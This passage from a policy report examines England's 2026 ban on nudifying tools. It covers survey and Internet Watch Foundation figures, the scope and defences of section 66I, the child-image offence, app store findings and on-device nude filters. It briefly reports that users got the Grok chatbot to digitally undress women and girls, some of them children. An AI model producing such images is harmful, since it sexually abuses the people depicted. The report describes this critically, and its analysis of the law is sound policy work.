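Girlguiding's result is the most comparable to the 2024 survey's, since both asked about seeing such images online. About 25% had seen them in Girlguiding's survey, against 6% in the 2024 one. The margin of error on each figure is only about two percentage points, so sampling error can't explain the gap. Nude deepfakes may have spread in the eight months between the surveys, but a fourfold rise seems unlikely. Differences in wording probably account for much of the gap. Girlguiding's term, "pornographic deepfake", could cover a face-swapped video that a teenager wouldn't call a nude deepfake. Girlguiding also included 18-year-olds, who can legally visit pornography sites.

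Thorn is the only one of these organisations with a figure for victims, the most obvious omission from the British survey. Its rate of about one in 17 is worrying, but it comes from another country and includes people up to the age of 20, so it isn't a substitute for a figure on British teenagers.

Lai cites a rise in reports of AI-generated CSAM to the Internet Watch Foundation, from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025. Part of that increase could be because more people were looking for the material or recognising it as AI-generated. Report Remove, a service that the foundation runs with Childline for children who want sexual images of themselves taken down, confirmed 846 reports between January and September 2025. In 161 of them (19%), the child said the images had been manipulated in some way. The government's December announcement attributed all of this manipulation to AI, but the foundation had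 written that it could include the use of ordinary photo-editing software.

A year after the 2024 survey, Lai reused its 13% figure and described it as the share of children who "had already encountered a nude deepfake". Internet Matters could itself have measured the trend by having Opinium repeat the 2024 questions.

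## The 2026 ban: what it covers and its first months

Parliament passed the ban just over four months after the government promised it. In the meantime, fake nudes became a worldwide story when users got Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to digitally undress women and girls. *Grok, Nudification and Addressing Online Harms to Women and Girls* (Herdale, 2026) describes a "deluge of reports" about this at the start of the year. In a Lords debate on 2 March, the Conservative peer Lord Davies of Gower said that Grok had publicly generated sexual content, some of it involving children (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

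Campaigners had concentrated on apps and sites built to undress people in images. Grok raised a problem they had mostly not addressed, since it is a general assistant with many ordinary uses.

Parliament had already made it an offence in 2025 to create a fake intimate image of an adult, or ask someone else to create one, without that person's consent or a reasonable belief that they had consented. Doughty Street Chambers' *The legal response to AI generated sexual deepfakes* explains that this extended the law to people who made such images but never shared them. The offence could not take effect until a minister set a start date. On 15 January 2026 the justice minister Alex Davies-Jones signed the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, which set the date at 6 February. The timing suggests that the scandal hurried the decision.

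The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which contains the ban on tools, became law on 29 April, according to a note for police forces by the law firm DWF (2026). The ban took effect on 29 June.

### What the offence covers

Section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds sections 66I to 66L to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Section 66I criminalises making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers websites that run a model for their customers as well as models that people download.

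A purported intimate image is, roughly, a convincing fake. The solicitor Holder explains that it must appear to be, or to include, a photograph or film of the person, must appear to be of an adult, and must show that person in an intimate state.

The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the developer made or supplied the thing for this use, so prosecutors don't have to prove what the developer intended. The developers in the Spanish school case said they had meant to "make people laugh", but that argument would probably fail in an English court.

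A defendant can avoid conviction by proving they took "all reasonable steps" to stop people using the tool to create such images without consent. The burden of proof is on the defendant, so a developer with no record of its safeguards would struggle. Separate defences protect the intelligence agencies, Ofcom's online safety staff, and people who are preventing or investigating crime.

Offenders face up to three years in prison, a fine, or both. Anyone sentenced to at least 12 months must also register with the police as a sex offender. If a company commits the offence, any director, manager or similar officer who consented to it or connived in it is also guilty. This could matter a good deal because the trade is made up of small websites, whose owners might otherwise close a fined company and open another.

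Internet companies don't commit the offence by providing access to a network or passing on what their users send. A company that stores a tool for a user is also exempt if it didn't know what the tool was when the user uploaded it and promptly removes the tool or blocks access once it does know.

### A nudifying site, a general model and an app store

The offence fits dedicated nudifying sites well because they offer a service and their home pages often make their purpose obvious, as Internet Matters found in its November 2025 search test.

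An operator would have to rely on the reasonable-steps defence. A notice telling users to get consent, with no check, is unlikely to count as taking all reasonable steps. A site might succeed if it made the person pictured prove their identity and agree to the image. Section 66I is therefore a little narrower than the ban "for everyone" that most teenagers supported in the 2024 survey, because it could still allow a tool that only consenting adults can use on themselves. Today's sites seem unlikely to survive on those customers alone.

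The developer of a general image model with working safeguards should be safe from liability. A reasonable person wouldn't think the developer supplies the model for making fake nudes, and if a court disagreed, the developer could point to the safeguards. The position is less certain for a company that finds out its model undresses people on request and leaves the feature running. "All the circumstances" presumably includes what the company knew and how its customers were using the product, so a court could conclude that it was supplying a nudifying tool among other things.

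The word "adapts" matters most for open-source models. Someone who takes a general model, trains it further to undress people and publishes the result commits the offence, while the developer of the original model probably doesn't. This is a sensible answer to the problem of scope in Internet Matters' 2024 proposal, which treated both developers alike. But it does little about copies already in circulation, because section 66I doesn't prohibit possession. Someone who downloads an adapted model and runs it at home breaks the law only when they make an image with it.

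The final wording also deals with most of an objection from the online-safety charity SWGfL, which warned in January 2026 that a "primary purpose" test would let multi-purpose apps escape the ban. Under that test, the developer of an app with ten features could have argued that undressing people was only one of them. Section 66I does not require nudifying to be the main use. A photo editor that never advertises nudity but produces it when a user asks is a harder case. Its developer could still argue that they supplied it for editing photographs, and the courts will have to decide how far the reasonable-person test reaches.

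An app store supplies apps in the ordinary sense of the word, but it can probably use the exemption for stored material because the Act's definition of an internet service provider includes anyone who provides a service over the internet. To qualify, the store must not have known that an app was a nudifying tool when the developer uploaded it. A store that reviews each app before listing it is more likely to have known, so the exemption slightly discourages careful checking. The exemption also covers only storage, so a store that takes money to advertise a nudifying app might find it harder to defend itself in court.

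Section 66I may not deliver what Internet Matters wanted from Google, Bing and Yahoo, because a search engine that links to somebody else's site doesn't obviously supply the tool on it. If the sites themselves close, though, fewer of them will appear in search results.

### Images of adults and images of children

Campaigners wanted the ban for children's sake. Section 66I concerns images that appear to show adults, but this limit matters less for schools than it may seem, because a site that undresses pictures of women falls under the section whoever its customers are. If a boy uses the site on a photograph of a 14-year-old classmate, the picture he makes is child sexual abuse material and not a purported intimate image, but the operator's guilt doesn't depend on that picture.

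Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds a separate offence to the Sexual Offences Act, as section 46A, for tools made to generate child sexual abuse (CSA) images. The legal term for such a tool is a "CSA image-generator".

| | Tools for images of adults | Tools for images of children |
|---|---|---|
| Provision in the 2003 Act | Section 66I | Section 46A |
| Making, adapting, supplying or offering | Offence | Offence |
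| Possessing | No offence | Offence |
| Maximum sentence | Three years | Five years |
| Main defence | Took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent | For possession and supply, did not know or have cause to suspect what the tool was |
| Status | In force since 29 June 2026 | Not in force in late August 2026 |

The possession offence is the more useful part against adult offenders. The police may never learn who adapted a model that circulates on a dark-web forum, but they can find a copy on a suspect's computer. Under section 46A that copy would be enough for a charge, even if the suspect had deleted every image.

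Neither section 72 nor its counterparts for Northern Ireland and Scotland had come into force by late August, according to the text of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 at that time. Oddly, the wider ban came into force first, even though the offence for child images was already in the Bill when the Children's Commissioner called for a wider ban in April 2025. Until section 72 starts, prosecutors could use section 66I against the supplier of a tool that also handles pictures of adults, but they can't charge anyone simply for having a model built to make abuse images of children.

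Pupils who only use a nudifying tool don't commit the section 66I offence. A boy who makes a fake nude of a girl under 18 commits an offence under the Protection of Children Act 1978, as he would have in 2024. If his target is a teacher or an 18-year-old classmate, the creation offence now applies. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, advises forces to consider the long-term effects of prosecuting children over sexual images they have produced, including labelling a child a "sex offender".

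Section 66I sets no minimum scale and doesn't require payment, so a pupil who sends a nudifying app to his friends, or lets them use his account, might technically commit the supply offence. It would be strange, though, to prosecute him as if he ran a business.

### Scotland, Northern Ireland and operators abroad

The ban, section 66I, applies only in England and Wales under the extent provisions of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, though people often describe it as a UK law. The rule about registering as a sex offender extends to the whole UK. The offence for child images has near-identical versions in each of the UK's three legal systems, but Scotland's covers only photographs and realistic fakes, while the others also cover some drawings and cartoons.

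Section 66I covers some conduct outside the UK. A British citizen who runs a nudifying site from Spain commits the offence, and so does a UK-incorporated company that does the same. That rule doesn't cover a developer working in Glasgow, which is in the UK. Prosecutors would need to show that the developer supplied the tool in England or Wales, or rely on Scots law.

Section 66I doesn't mention foreign companies with foreign owners. A prosecutor could argue that a site supplies its service in England whenever somebody in England uses it. Even if a court agreed, the police would have to find the operator and bring them to trial. Another section of the Act makes a company, including one incorporated abroad, guilty when one of its senior managers commits an offence in the course of their role. But it doesn't cover conduct entirely outside the UK unless the company would have been guilty anyway.

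Regulation may eventually work better than prosecution. The Act lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act to put duties on AI services, including those run from abroad with links to the UK, and to let Ofcom enforce those duties with fines. The duties could cover illegal AI-generated content or the use of AI services to commit certain crimes. They would bring the law closer to the oversight of AI models that Internet Matters asked for, although the power doesn't itself require models to be approved before release. Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026, unless they have put forward draft regulations before then.

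### The first five months

The Home Office published non-statutory guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, on 15 October 2026, three and a half months after the offence began. It is for chief officers of police and the heads of the transport, defence and nuclear police forces. The delay probably didn't help early enforcement, since officers had to enforce a new offence that depends on what a reasonable person would think of a piece of software.

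Government announcements don't yet show how often the police have used the offence. On 2 December the Ministry of Justice (2026), in *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse*, listed the ban on nudifying tools among the steps it had already taken, but gave no figures for arrests, charges or blocked sites. The eight-week call for evidence is about what to do next, and includes degrading images that aren't intimate, such as an ordinary photograph that someone reposts with sexualised comments.

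Meanwhile, nudifying apps remained easy to get from the two largest app stores, at least in the United States. In *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026), the Tech Transparency Project, an American group that investigates large technology companies, describes a test using accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy in the US. There were two accounts for Apple's store and two for Google's, and one of each pair had parental controls switched on. Researchers entered 14 search phrases and tried the first 15 apps that came up for each. Google blocked four of the phrases and Apple blocked five.

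The test accounts could reach 135 apps that the Tech Transparency Project counted as nudifying apps, and parental controls didn't prevent the downloads. Both stores also showed the accounts ads for such apps. According to the group, the stores rely on developers' descriptions to set age ratings, so a developer can get a low rating by leaving out the sexual features. Some apps kept working on the test phones after the stores had removed them.

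The count depends on what an app could do, not on how its developer advertised it. Researchers tested whether photo and video apps would undress clothed women in AI-generated pictures, and whether face-swapping apps would accept a naked body. General editing apps could therefore count, and the download figures suggest that many did. The 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads, an average of about 41 million each, and most users presumably had other uses for them. Downloads indicate how widely available the capability is, but not how many people have made a fake nude.

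This makes the test a poor measure of whether the English ban is working, even apart from its American setting. Some of the 135 apps would clearly be nudifying tools under section 66I. Others are the multi-purpose apps that SWGfL was worried about, and a court might or might not decide that the section covers them.

The companies' responses were more encouraging, although an outside group had to find the apps first. Three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked for comment, Apple added a rule against apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tightened its rules on hidden features. Google said it had suspended apps that broke its rules and restricted related search terms. To keep its exemption in England, a store must respond in much the same way once it knows about an app.

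The problem was growing quickly before the ban, according to figures from the Internet Watch Foundation. In the first half of 2026, its Report Remove service received 420 reports in which the child believed at least some of the imagery was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Its analysts confirmed child sexual abuse material in 268 of the 2026 reports and 221 of those from 2025.

The increase seems to have come suddenly. The foundation had earlier counted 161 confirmed reports of this kind for January to September 2025, about 54 a quarter. The full-year total implies another 60 in the last three months. In the first half of 2026, the average was 134 a quarter, more than twice as many. News about Grok may have made children more willing to report fakes, but such a steep rise is hard to explain by awareness alone.

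These figures end on 30 June, the day after the ban began, so they can't show whether it has worked. They are a useful baseline for the second half of 2026, whose figures will be more informative. The Internet Watch Foundation also found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Even a successful ban on commercial nudifying sites might barely affect that count if most of the images come from offenders who run their own models.

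### Blocking nude images on children's devices

On 9 September 2026 the government decided to legislate to keep nude images off children's phones, instead of relying on technology companies to cooperate. Apple and Google had made some progress in talks since June, but not enough, according to *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026).

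Under the plan, devices would block nude images for anyone under 18 in the camera, the device's own apps and other companies' apps. The filters would be on by default, and only adults who had passed a reliable age check could turn them off. The government gave no date for the legislation and said it would reconsider whether it was needed if companies acted first.

This could cover cases that the ban on tools can't. A phone that blocks nude images should stop a boy from seeing what a nudifying site has made, wherever its operator lives, and stop his classmates from opening the picture if he sends it. But he could still use an adult's device, and the filter wouldn't stop an adult offender from turning a girl's holiday photograph into a fake nude, because the original isn't nude.

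The obvious objection is privacy, because software that blocks nude pictures has to examine every picture on the phone, including those in private messages. A government that can require a filter for nudity could also later require one for something else. Adults would also have to prove their age to use their own cameras without the filter.

Supporters can reply that the software can do this checking on the phone itself, without sending a picture or a report to anyone. The Internet Watch Foundation argues that on-device detection has a "powerful role to play" against child sexual abuse. The reply is good as long as the law guarantees that nothing is sent, but the three principles the government published in September don't ban sending data from the filter to companies or the police. They also don't limit what companies may keep from the age checks.
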